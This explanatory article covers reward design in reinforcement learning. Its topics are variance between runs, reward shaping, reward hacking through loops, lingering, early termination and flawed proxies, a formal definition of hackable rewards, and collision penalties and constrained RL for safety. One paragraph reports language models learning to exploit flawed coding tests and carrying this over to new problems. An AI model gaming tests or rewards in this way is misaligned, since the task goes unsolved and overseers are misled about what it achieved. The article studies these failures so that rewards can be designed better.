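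A useful report therefore plots every run and gives the number that failed, with the threshold for failure. It also needs both confidence intervals and tolerance intervals, which readers easily confuse. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about a summary such as the mean, and it shrinks as runs accumulate. It can be computed with the bootstrap, which draws ten results from the ten with replacement, takes their mean, repeats this thousands of times, and keeps the middle 95% of the means. For the imaginary runs above, that gives 0.36 to 0.90. A tolerance interval estimates the range that contains, say, 90% of individual runs, and it stays wide if the runs really differ. Someone who plans to train one robot and use it needs the tolerance interval.

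Patterson and colleagues show that a method looks better and more consistent on Mountain Car with a time limit of 200 steps per episode than with a limit of 10,000, because the shorter limit restricts how low a stuck run can score.

Changing only the seed doesn't capture all the variation, either. When Sahu and Pandey varied training data and seeds separately, the seed explained at most 10% of the variance. The rest came from which data the run used and from differences between repeats with the same data and seed. Researchers should therefore repeat the whole procedure, including data collection.

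### Noise and scale in dense rewards

Dense rewards avoid empty batches, but they bring noise of their own. If each of 100 rewards varies independently by the same amount, their sum has a standard deviation ten times that of a single reward. As with any long return, an early action gets credit or blame for all of that variation. (Some added rewards avoid this: Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that one form of shaping can leave the errors that drive learning exactly as they were.)

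In *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, Han and Yang (2026) calculated update noise for simple control systems that receive a penalty at every step for their distance from a target and the effort they use. The noise typically grew relative to the gradient as the policy approached the best one. In unstable systems, its variance also grew exponentially with episode length. In one experiment, a single bad update near the optimum ruined the policy. A larger batch only delayed the collapse, while using the exact gradient prevented it. Much of the added noise comes from the policy becoming less random as it improves, which could also happen with a sparse reward. Still, training with a dense reward can start smoothly and become unstable later.

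Results also vary between runs when rewards are dense. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings, rewarding it for moving forward. It split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' learning curves differed significantly.

A rare reward or penalty adds more noise when it is large. Suppose an engineer adds a penalty of 100 for touching lava, and 1% of episodes end that way. The penalty adds 99 to the variance of the return, while a goal reward of 1 can add at most 0.25. Updates then depend mostly on how many lava accidents a batch happens to contain. Value estimates are also harder to learn because they have to fit both ordinary steps and rare, enormous losses. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) describes this problem in an electricity grid,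 where line failures produce penalties orders of magnitude larger than a normal step's cost.

The remedy in that work is to subtract each episode's mean reward and divide by its standard deviation. This would make the minimum-time reward useless, because every −1 would become 0. Subtracting a constant from each reward can also change which policy is best when episodes vary in length. For example, if the minimum-time reward were shifted from −1 to +1, the robot would earn most by never arriving. For this reason, *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rescales rewards but doesn't shift them.

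*K-Score* (2026) points out that rescaling rewards causes its own problems when their statistics change during training. Suppose a program divides each reward by the standard deviation of recent rewards. While the robot reaches the goal once in 10,000 steps, a reward of 1 for arriving becomes about 100. Once it arrives every 15 steps, the same reward becomes about 4. The earliest and luckiest successes therefore affect the policy most.

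Scaling the reward sensibly can help a great deal. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained a Q-learning agent to adjust the settings of a search algorithm. Dividing the reward by the problem size raised the rate at which the agent found good policies from 0.05 to 0.29 on a medium-sized problem, although the best results came early and performance later became erratic.

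## How a dense reward can be maximised without completing the task

If a robot can earn more from a dense reward's intermediate steps than from completing the task, the policy that earns the most reward doesn't complete the task, and more effective training only makes the robot more likely to learn that policy. Engineers can often spot this problem before training by doing some simple arithmetic.

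### Cycles

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives the example of a bicycle on a line of four cells, with the goal just beyond the last one. The move into the goal earns a reward of 100, and every other move earns a reward of −1. To speed up learning, the engineer adds 3 to the reward for each move towards the goal except the move into it, and adds nothing for moves away from it.

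A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still costs 1, so a bicycle that shuttles between two cells makes a profit of 1 per round trip. If it never stops, its return is

$$2 - \gamma + 2\gamma^2 - \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

If it rides straight from the first cell to the goal, its return is $2 + 2\gamma + 2\gamma^2 + 100\gamma^3$.

| Discount factor γ | Shuttling forever | Riding straight to the goal |
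|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 51 | 103 |
| 0.995 | 101 | 104 |
| 0.999 | 501 | 106 |

Shuttling becomes the better option when γ is just above 0.995. Engineers often raise γ so that a distant goal still matters at the start of the route, but here that would favour shuttling. Klassen's version has no discounting, so endless shuttling earns more than any finite goal reward.

A time limit caps the reward from shuttling, but shuttling can still earn more than riding straight to the goal. With a limit of 324 steps, as on the lava grid, and no discounting, shuttling to the end earns 162 and riding straight to the goal earns 106. An agent that can observe the elapsed time could earn 266 by shuttling for 320 steps and then riding to the goal, which completes the task as late as possible.

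In general, if the bonus is $b$ and the step cost is $c$, a round trip makes a profit when

$$b > (1+\gamma)\,c.$$

With a bonus of 2, endless shuttling would have earned only about 0.5 in total. The engineer could also subtract 3 from the reward for each move away from the goal. Potential-based shaping generalises this idea.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the half of each circle that took it towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half. Circles of a certain size are also very stable on a bicycle, which made the behaviour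 easy to sustain. The step-closer reward on the lava grid has the same flaw.

One-sided bonuses are still in use, sometimes for a good reason. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trains a simulated robot arm to reach a target without hitting two pillars. The arm earns a bonus for getting closer and receives no extra penalty for moving away, which leaves it free to make detours. But its distance to the target, in metres, is also subtracted from its reward at every step. Suppose the arm alternates between 15 and 20 centimetres from the target on successive steps. Each round trip loses 0.35 in reward and includes 0.05 metres of progress, so the bonus would need a weight above 7 for the loop to earn a positive net reward. Hao also penalises every step, which raises the threshold further.

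### Lingering

A robot can collect payments without moving at all. Suppose it earns $c$ for every step it spends near the goal and $R$ for finishing, which ends the episode. Finishing now is worth $R$. Waiting one more step and then finishing is worth $c + \gamma R$, which is more if

$$c > (1-\gamma)R, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{c}{1-\gamma} > R.$$

The left side of the second form is the return from staying forever. If delaying completion by one step increases the return, so does delaying it by another, and the best policy never finishes. With $R = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, any reward above 1 per step is enough to cause this. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the threshold drops to 0.1.

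Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Sight Over Site*, trained a robot to find a position from which it could see a given object. The robot received a reward of 10 for success and −10 for a collision or for running out of time after 100 steps. It also received a reward for facing the object. During training, it often turned on the spot until time ran out, because it could collect the facing reward without going anywhere.

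In the published version of the reward, a robot earns up to 0.2 per step for facing the object, or 0.15 after a step penalty of 0.05. Over a whole episode that comes to about 15, which the penalty for running out of time reduces to 5. A successful run earns roughly 15: 10 for success and up to about 5 for moving closer. A robot that succeeds reliably therefore earns more by attempting the task, but if more than about 40% of its attempts end in a collision, as is often the case early in training, it earns more by staying where it is and facing the object.

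Kuhlmann and colleagues had scaled the facing reward down to stop it from dominating. At a weight of 1, lingering would have earned about 84. They also added a penalty of 0.5 per step for staying near the same spot for more than three steps, which changes the net reward per step from 0.15 to −0.35. The penalty depends on where the robot was a few steps earlier, so the reward is no longer strictly state-based.

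An agent can also linger at an intermediate stage when finishing the task earns far more reward. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Their published reward gives 0.25 for each step with the brick lifted and 1 for each step with the bricks stacked. While designing the reward, they found that the arm sometimes didn't stack the brick, because the lifting reward would stop before the stacking reward started.

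Suppose 100 steps remain and stacking the brick would leave the arm without either reward for 20 of them. Holding the brick throughout earns 25, and stacking it earns 80. The policy with the highest return stacks the brick, but a robot that has never done so has only collected data on the initial drop in reward. Each small change towards letting go lowers its return, so training moves it back to holding on.

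Rewards that are never negative encourage delay throughout a task. They are common in adversarial imitation learning, in which a neural network learns to distinguish an expert's steps from the robot's, and the robot earns more for steps that look like the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows the effect with two states, A and B, and a goal. The expert goes from A to B and then to the goal. The robot earns about 0.3 for moving from A to B and 0.48 for going from B to the goal. It earns almost nothing for going back from B to A, because the expert never does that.

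With $\gamma = 0.99$, copying the expert gives a return of 0.77. Going back to A once before finishing gives 1.06, because the robot collects the 0.3 twice. The learned reward correctly gives no credit for the useless step back to A, but the robot still gets a higher return by taking it.

### Ending the episode early

Some versions of adversarial imitation learning use rewards that are never positive, which can encourage the robot to end the episode early. The robot receives no further reward after an episode ends, so if the rewards ahead are negative, ending the episode gives it a higher total than continuing. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this problem "termination bias" and calls the tendency to prolong episodes when rewards are positive "survival bias".

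*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks, includes two versions of a task in which the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step gives +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A learning algorithm biased towards ending episodes does well when each step gives −1 and badly when each step gives +1. Testing on only one version could therefore make a faulty algorithm look good.

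For a robot on the way to a goal, the cheapest way to end an episode may be a crash. Suppose each step costs $c$. The safe route takes $N$ steps and earns $R$ at the goal, while a crash takes $n$ steps and costs a penalty $K$. Without discounting, crashing is better when

$$K + R < c\,(N - n).$$

If lava ended the episode on the lava grid, an agent with the minimum-time reward would score higher by crashing after 3 steps than by taking the 15-step safe route, unless the goal reward and crash penalty added up to more than 12.

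The distance reward has the same problem, because minus the distance to the goal is also a negative reward at every step. These rewards add up to −61.9 on the safe route. Driving straight into the lava gives −7.81, −7.21 and −6.71, a total of −21.7. The goal reward and penalty would now have to add up to more than 40 for the safe route to score higher. The dense reward makes the problem worse here because the robot receives its most negative rewards while it is far from the goal, and crashing ends them early.

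Hao's robot arm also loses reward at every step. In preliminary runs in which a collision ended the episode, the policies came to collide every time. Hao describes this as a failure to learn, but the inequality would also explain it if the collision penalty was too small compared with the reward the arm would lose by continuing. In the main experiments, a collision incurs a penalty but the episode continues, so the arm can't avoid later losses by hitting a pillar.

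Kostrikov and colleagues deal with the bias by learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of leaving it at 0. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* points out that this can still go wrong when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task, as when a robot can either arrive or crash. The size of the collision penalty is harder to choose, and it also affects how much risk a robot takes on the way.

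### Proxies

Some rewards measure something that usually goes along with the task, in the hope that more of one means more of the other. Suppose completing the task earns $F$ points, while a loop elsewhere earns $k$ points every $L$ seconds. In an episode of $T$ seconds, the loop wins if

$$\frac{kT}{L} > F.$$

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the route and get no direct reward for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect how well a player raced. Their agent instead learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

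Circling earned more points than the boat could get by finishing the course normally. If finishing were worth 1,000 points and a five-second circle earned 30, the boat would earn more by circling after 34 circles, which would take less than three minutes. Better driving would not have fixed this, because the boat could also have used that skill to circle more effectively.

*Specification gaming* (DeepMind, 2020), an overview of such failures, discusses the boat as an example of badly designed shaping. But the points were the game's own score, not an addition to a correct reward. The base reward was already a proxy, so to fix the problem, the engineer would have had to write a reward for finishing the race as well as replace the guidance.

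A small flaw in a proxy can let a policy earn reward without completing the task, as the Lego arm shows. Popov and colleagues gave the arm a grasping reward when the brick was more than 3 centimetres above the table, because a brick at that height should be in the arm's grip. But they mistakenly measured the height from the brick's underside. The arm turned the brick over, which raised the underside and earned the reward without a grasp.

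*Specification gaming* originally described the reward as depending on the height of the brick's underside. A reader wondered why the arm hadn't put the upturned brick on top of the other one, which would have raised the underside further. One of the overview's authors replied that the reward was a fixed bonus above 3 centimetres. The arm already earned the full bonus by flipping the brick on the table, and stacking it upside down would have been harder and earned no more.

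With the published reward values, a correct stack would still have earned four times as much per step as a flip. If an attempt to stack succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise earns nothing, then, ignoring the time each takes, flipping earns more on average when $p < 0.25$. A robot that is still learning to stack can therefore learn to favour flipping before it succeeds at stacking often enough to earn more that way.

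Popov and colleagues couldn't simply drop the intermediate rewards, because the arm didn't learn the task at all when only a finished stack earned a reward and each episode started with both bricks on the table.

### When the goal test is wrong

A sparse reward gives the robot nothing before it completes the task, but computing the reward still requires a test of success. In a grid world, the test compares the robot's cell with the goal cell. For a robot in a kitchen, the test may be another neural network that classifies camera images.

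In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a network that takes eight frames of an attempt and estimates the probability of success at the end. Over five training runs, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, and the rate at which the arm failed and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the simulator checked the drawer and gave the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate barely changed.

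The network had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But in most of the failures the arm achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise. When the failure was an attempt that opened the wrong drawer, the network scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

To explain why both rates rose, Luo and colleagues use a standard result about training with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. If $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the initial probability of an attempt $\tau$ and $r(\tau)$ is its reward, the best policy under that penalty is

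$$\pi^*(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose successes and wrong-drawer attempts both score 0.8, all other failures score 0.2, and $\beta$ is 1. Successes then rise from 17% to 25% of attempts, and wrong-drawer attempts rise from 14% to 20%. Both replace attempts that scored less. The wrong drawer doesn't have to score higher than the right one for training to make it more common.

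The problem also occurred on a physical arm. After training with Robometer, the arm opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3%. The success rate rose too, from 10.8% to 17.5%, so tracking only that rate would have missed the increase in wrong openings. In a second task, the arm had to stack a particular cube with a decoy nearby. Luo and colleagues correctly predicted which of three arrangements would cause errors, and in that arrangement training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%.

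A similar problem arises when language models learn to program from pass/fail tests, because code can pass by exploiting a flaw in the tests without solving the task. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning produced less test exploitation than they had expected. In separate experiments with supervised training, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried test exploitation over to new problems much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. Whether a model learns to exploit flawed tests therefore depends partly on the model.

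### Hackable pairs of rewards

The failures above have something in common: the reward ranks two behaviours one way and the intended task ranks them the other way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a definition. They assume that a "true" reward function captures the intended task, and compare it with the reward the robot trains on. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under the two rewards. The pair is hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

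$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and improving the policy under one reward can never make it worse under the other.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the engineer rewards only the attic, the reward is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth more. If the engineer rewards the attic and the bedroom, the reward is unhackable as long as the robot doesn't choose which rooms to clean at random, because leaving out the kitchen never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one.

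The pair of rewards becomes hackable when policies can be random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The incomplete reward gives 0.6 to the first and 0.5 to the second, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5, so the policy that scores higher on the incomplete reward is the worse one.

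Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost always the case. If the set contains all policies, including random ones, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or at least one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return. (The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case.) The goal reward and the discounted minimum-time reward on the lava grid are an exception because they rank all policies identically.

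The proof relies on the fact that expected return is a weighted sum. For each state and action, we count how often a policy takes that action in that state, discounting later uses. The expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its reward. We can therefore treat a policy as a point in a high-dimensional space, with these counts as its coordinates, and a reward as a direction in which the return increases. If two nontrivial rewards point in different directions, some small step from one policy to another increases the return under one reward and decreases it under the other, which makes the pair hackable.

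This argument applies to any set of policies that contains a region, however small, in which the policy can shift slightly in every direction. Many restricted sets contain such a region. For example, we might consider only policies whose return is close to the best possible, because training will discard the others, or only policies that take one particular action in each state at least 99% of the time. The theorem applies to both sets, so neither restriction makes an ordinary proxy unhackable.

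A finite set of policies contains no such region. Deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, form a finite set if the numbers of states and actions are finite. For any true reward, and any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently, Skalse and colleagues prove that some other non-trivial reward ranks the policies differently but is still unhackable. This doesn't guarantee that the engineer's reward is unhackable. The cleaning robot has only eight deterministic policies, and rewarding just the attic still fails.

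Neural networks can fall between these cases. A robot's camera can produce far more different images than its network has parameters, so the network can't adjust its behaviour for each image separately. Its possible policies form an infinite set that may not contain the kind of region the theorem needs. Skalse and colleagues show with two small examples that an unhackable pair may or may not exist in such sets, and they leave the general question open.

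Guarantees are easier to prove for very small sets of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired reward, and proves that the repaired and true rewards are not hackable on that set. Switching from the reference policy to the new one therefore cannot improve the repaired reward while harming the true one. The proof doesn't cover the policies that the robot may pass through during training.

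Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition treats a tiny disagreement the same as a disastrous one. It also counts excellent policies that score badly on the proxy, even though a robot is unlikely to discover them while learning something else.

The bicycle on the line of cells shows that a pair of rewards can be hackable even when the same policy is best under both. At $\gamma = 0.99$, riding straight to the goal is the best policy with or without the bonus, so training that finds the best policy would complete the task. But the two rewards rank some other policies in opposite orders. Suppose the bicycle can also wait, for a reward of −1 per step. One policy shuttles forever. Another waits in the first cell, sets off with a 1% chance at each step, and then rides to the goal. With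 the bonus, shuttling earns 51 and the late starter earns 2. Without it, shuttling earns −100 and the late starter earns about −2.5.

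## How a reward-maximising policy can be unsafe

A policy can complete the task on nearly every attempt and still be dangerous, if the reward makes a risky route worth taking. In *Tactical Reward Shaping*, Zhang and Rosendo (2019) trained robots for a shooting contest in which a robot had to approach one enemy and avoid another. With a reward of minus the distance to the target, the robot took the shortest path, which passed close enough to the other enemy to come under fire. After they added a penalty that depended on the distance to the second enemy, the robot learned a safer path. (As printed, the penalty grows when the robot moves away from that enemy, so the formula probably contains a sign error.)

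### The price of a collision

If an engineer subtracts a penalty for each collision from the other rewards, the policy with the highest return will risk a collision whenever the expected extra reward exceeds the expected penalty.

Suppose a delivery robot has three options. A shortcut earns 50 on average with a 2.5% risk of collision, a longer route earns 40 with a 0.5% risk, and standing still earns 0 with no risk. With a penalty of $C$ per collision, the shortcut has an expected return of $50 - 0.025C$ and the longer route $40 - 0.005C$.

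| Penalty C | Shortcut | Longer route | Standing still | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.5 | 39.5 | 0 | Shortcut |
| 500 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 0 | Tie between the routes |
| 1,000 | 25 | 35 | 0 | Longer route |
| 8,000 | −150 | 0 | 0 | Tie between longer route and standing still |
| 10,000 | −200 | −10 | 0 | Standing still |

The robot takes the longer route only if the penalty is between 500 and 8,000. Below 500, it takes the shortcut, because the ten extra points outweigh the expected penalty from two extra percentage points of risk. Above 8,000, it does not move.

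That range looks generous, but to calculate it the engineer has to know the risks, which depend on how well the robot will drive after training. And some tasks have no suitable penalty. If the risks are 3.5% for the shortcut and 3% for the longer route, the longer route beats the shortcut only when $C$ is above 2,000, and beats standing still only when $C$ is below 1,333. The robot takes the shortcut up to a penalty of about 1,429 and stands still above that. In general, if the routes earn $v$ with risk $p$, a suitable penalty exists only if

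$$\frac{v_{\text{long}}}{p_{\text{long}}} > \frac{v_{\text{short}}}{p_{\text{short}}}.$$

The longer route has to earn more reward per unit of risk. The two ratios are 8,000 and 2,000 in the first example, but 1,333 and 1,429 in the second.

*Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing* (Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan, 2021) reports how rewards for speed affect crashes in simulated model cars. The cars earned 1 for completing a lap on a track with random obstacles and lost 1 for a crash. With no other reward, a car averaged 11.1 seconds per lap and completed 99.8% of 1,000 test laps. An extra reward for driving fast along a precalculated racing line cut the average to 8.8 seconds but lowered the completion rate to 94.3%. Rewarding speed did not always make the car less safe. When the same reward used the centre line of the track instead, the car averaged 9.4 seconds and completed 99.9% of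 its laps.

### What published driving rewards imply

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked whether published rewards for self-driving cars penalise crashes sensibly. They reviewed 19 papers, ten of them in detail. For each of those ten, they estimated the return its reward would give to three imaginary trips: one that reaches the destination, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. Almost everyone would rank staying parked above crashing, but of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash a higher return.

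In most of these cases, the car earned plenty of reward before it crashed, so it didn't need the crash to end the episode and spare it later penalties. One reward, published with the driving simulator CARLA, gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for a crash that caused total damage. A crash halfway along a one-kilometre route earned about 501 points, and staying parked earned 0. Another reward subtracted points at every step the car drove below its target speed. Staying parked until time ran out lost 3,711 points, while the crash earned 175.

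Two rewards ranked the trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk each one tolerated. Let $G$ be the return of a trip. They looked for the success probability $p$ at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

For a reward designed for crossing intersections, the three returns were −1 for staying parked, 0.8 for success and −10.1 for a crash. Driving and staying parked therefore have equal expected returns when the probability of success is $p = 9.1/10.9 \approx 0.83$, or about five successful trips per crash. Each trip is only about 20 metres long, so driving earns more than staying parked if the car covers more than 0.11 km per collision. The threshold for the other reward was 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that a car crashing once every 1.02 km would crash about 2,000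 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

These figures describe the rewards, not the trained cars, which may drive better or worse. They also depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and they leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. One of the seven rewards came from a racing video game, where road safety is not the standard. But modest changes in the assumptions would not close the gap of three orders of magnitude.

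Researchers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low. Suppose the delivery robot, early in training, collides on 15% of its trips through the shortcut and 10% of its trips on the longer route. Any penalty above 400 then makes standing still the best option, and a robot that stands still never learns to drive better. But the engineer in the first example needs a penalty above 500 to keep the trained robot off the shortcut. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the robot improves.

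Their paper turns the audit into eight checks that apply to rewards for other tasks too.

| Problem to look for | Example from driving |
|---|---|
| Shaping with no guarantee that it is harmless | 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. One penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. |
| Rankings of trips that people would reject | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked. |
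| Too much tolerance of risk | None of the 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's. |
| Loopholes that trained policies exploit | A racing car kept to the middle of the track, where it earned most, and so missed the best racing line. |
| Missing outcomes | A reward for progress that ignores passengers' comfort permits violent acceleration. |
| Outcomes that count twice | A collision penalty and a charge for repairs both include damage to the car. |
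| Tuning by trial and error | All 8 research teams that described their process had adjusted the reward until the policy looked satisfactory. |
| An incomplete description | Only 1 of 10 papers fully stated the reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode. |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks is flawed, while failing one of the last four is a warning sign. Designing a reward by trial and error is risky because the engineer tunes it to one learning algorithm and one length of training, then often trains the final policy for longer.

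Knox and colleagues also propose expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of a death would add $11.60 to the cost of a trip. This makes the trade-off easier to inspect, but a sufficiently profitable trip would still justify the risk.

### Safety during training and afterwards

Even a perfectly chosen penalty does not guarantee few collisions while the robot learns. Suppose the robot collides on 5% of its 10,000 training trips, and on 0.5% of trips once trained. Training then causes 500 collisions, as many as the trained robot would cause in 100,000 trips. Those 500 collisions are harmless in a simulator, but on a real street they may matter more than the final policy's behaviour.

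Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend reporting three numbers: the final policy's return, its safety cost per episode, and the average safety cost per step over all of training. They acknowledge that a run swinging between very safe and very dangerous policies can have the same average cost per step as a steady one.

They also point out that an agent that learns only from its latest experience, with no memory of older episodes or model of the world, has to keep having accidents to keep learning about them.

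### Setting a limit instead of a price

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) describes a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy. In constrained reinforcement learning, the engineer chooses an acceptable collision rate instead of a fixed fine, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

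The mathematical framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost function, which gives a number for each unsafe step, and a limit $d$. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

Most methods solve it with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which plays the part of the fine. The policy maximises $J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$ while the algorithm updates the multiplier:

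$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta_\lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big).$$

The penalty rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is safer than it needs to be. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that agents trained this way usually learn two value functions, one for future reward and one for future cost, so they don't have to relearn both when the penalty changes.

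Suppose each collision by the delivery robot has a cost of 1, and the collision rate is limited to 1%. The shortcut (2.5%) breaks the limit, and the longer route (0.5%) is safer than necessary. The best policy within the limit takes the shortcut on a quarter of trips and the longer route on the rest, for a collision rate of 1% and a return of 42.5 before any fine. A fine of 500 per collision makes the two routes equally good, so this mixture is also optimal once the fine is included.

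The algorithm can have trouble settling there. Suppose $\eta_\lambda$ is 8,000, the fine starts at 0, and the robot always takes the best route for the current fine. The shortcut exceeds the limit by 0.015, so each update adds 120 to the fine until it reaches 600. The robot then switches to the longer route, and each update subtracts 40. After three updates the fine is back at 480, the robot returns to the shortcut, and the cycle repeats. The collision rate averages 1% over the cycle, but if training stops while the fine is 480, the robot keeps a policy with a rate of 2.5%.

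Real policies change more gradually, but the same thing happens to them. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace violations during training to a multiplier that overshoots and oscillates. The standard update responds only to the accumulated excess cost. They add terms for the current excess and for how quickly the cost is changing, as in controllers that keep machines at a set speed or temperature. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) finds that oscillating multipliers in existing methods still lead agents back to high-reward, high-risk policies.

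The engineer no longer has to guess the size of the penalty, but still has to choose the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of the software library OmniSafe, warns that large values for these settings can leave the agent with little reward, while small ones can lead to constraint violations.

A constraint can't fix the second example either. If the shortcut has a 3.5% risk, the longer route has a 3% risk and the limit is 3%, the best policy takes the shortcut on six trips out of seven and stands still on the seventh. This earns about 42.9 on average, compared with 40 for always taking the longer route. If the engineer wants every delivery to happen, the task has to require it.

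A more basic objection to constraints is that someone still has to write the cost function and may forget a hazard. Ray and colleagues accept this, but argue that separating what a robot should do from what it must not do still helps, because a rule such as not hitting people applies to many tasks, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for another. This seems right for collisions, though a cost function that counts only contact would not penalise a robot that frightens people by passing at high speed.

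### What the benchmarks measured

Safety Gym, the set of simulated tasks that accompanied the paper, has three robots that move to goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. The robots receive dense rewards for progress and a separate cost of 1 for each unsafe step. The experiments allowed an average of at most 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode.

Ray and colleagues trained agents on 18 of these tasks with three seeds each. The table gives averages relative to ordinary PPO, which ignored the costs. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) calculates a new penalty at each update to keep the policy within the limit.

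| Method | Return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier removed nearly all of the excess cost, but also about three quarters of the return. The simplest robot kept 35% of PPO's return, while a four-legged robot that had learned to walk well without constraints kept almost none. CPO had a stronger theoretical case for safety during training but exceeded the limit on nearly every task. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, also found that Lagrangian methods were the safest overall and that CPO-type methods were better at preserving reward than at staying within limits.

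Recent methods do better, at least in simulation. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual multiplier update with one that avoids jumps between extreme values. Its agents met the cost limit in all six settings tested, and in several settings of the HASARD benchmark they earned more reward than the human baseline at a lower average cost. Handling several limits at once remains harder. *LOCU* (2026) found that, on a task with more than one constraint, the controller-style multiplier followed the limits steadily only within a narrow range of settings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller to reduce oscillation, but leaves tests on real robots to future work.

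### Why an average limit allows collisions

All of these results concern average cost. A policy that collides on 0.5% of trips meets a limit of 1%, but it has a 39% chance of at least one collision in 100 trips. Average cost also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A robot meets Safety Gym's limit whether it takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode or none in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth. A limit of 0 would rule out collisions, but in the delivery example only standing still meets it.

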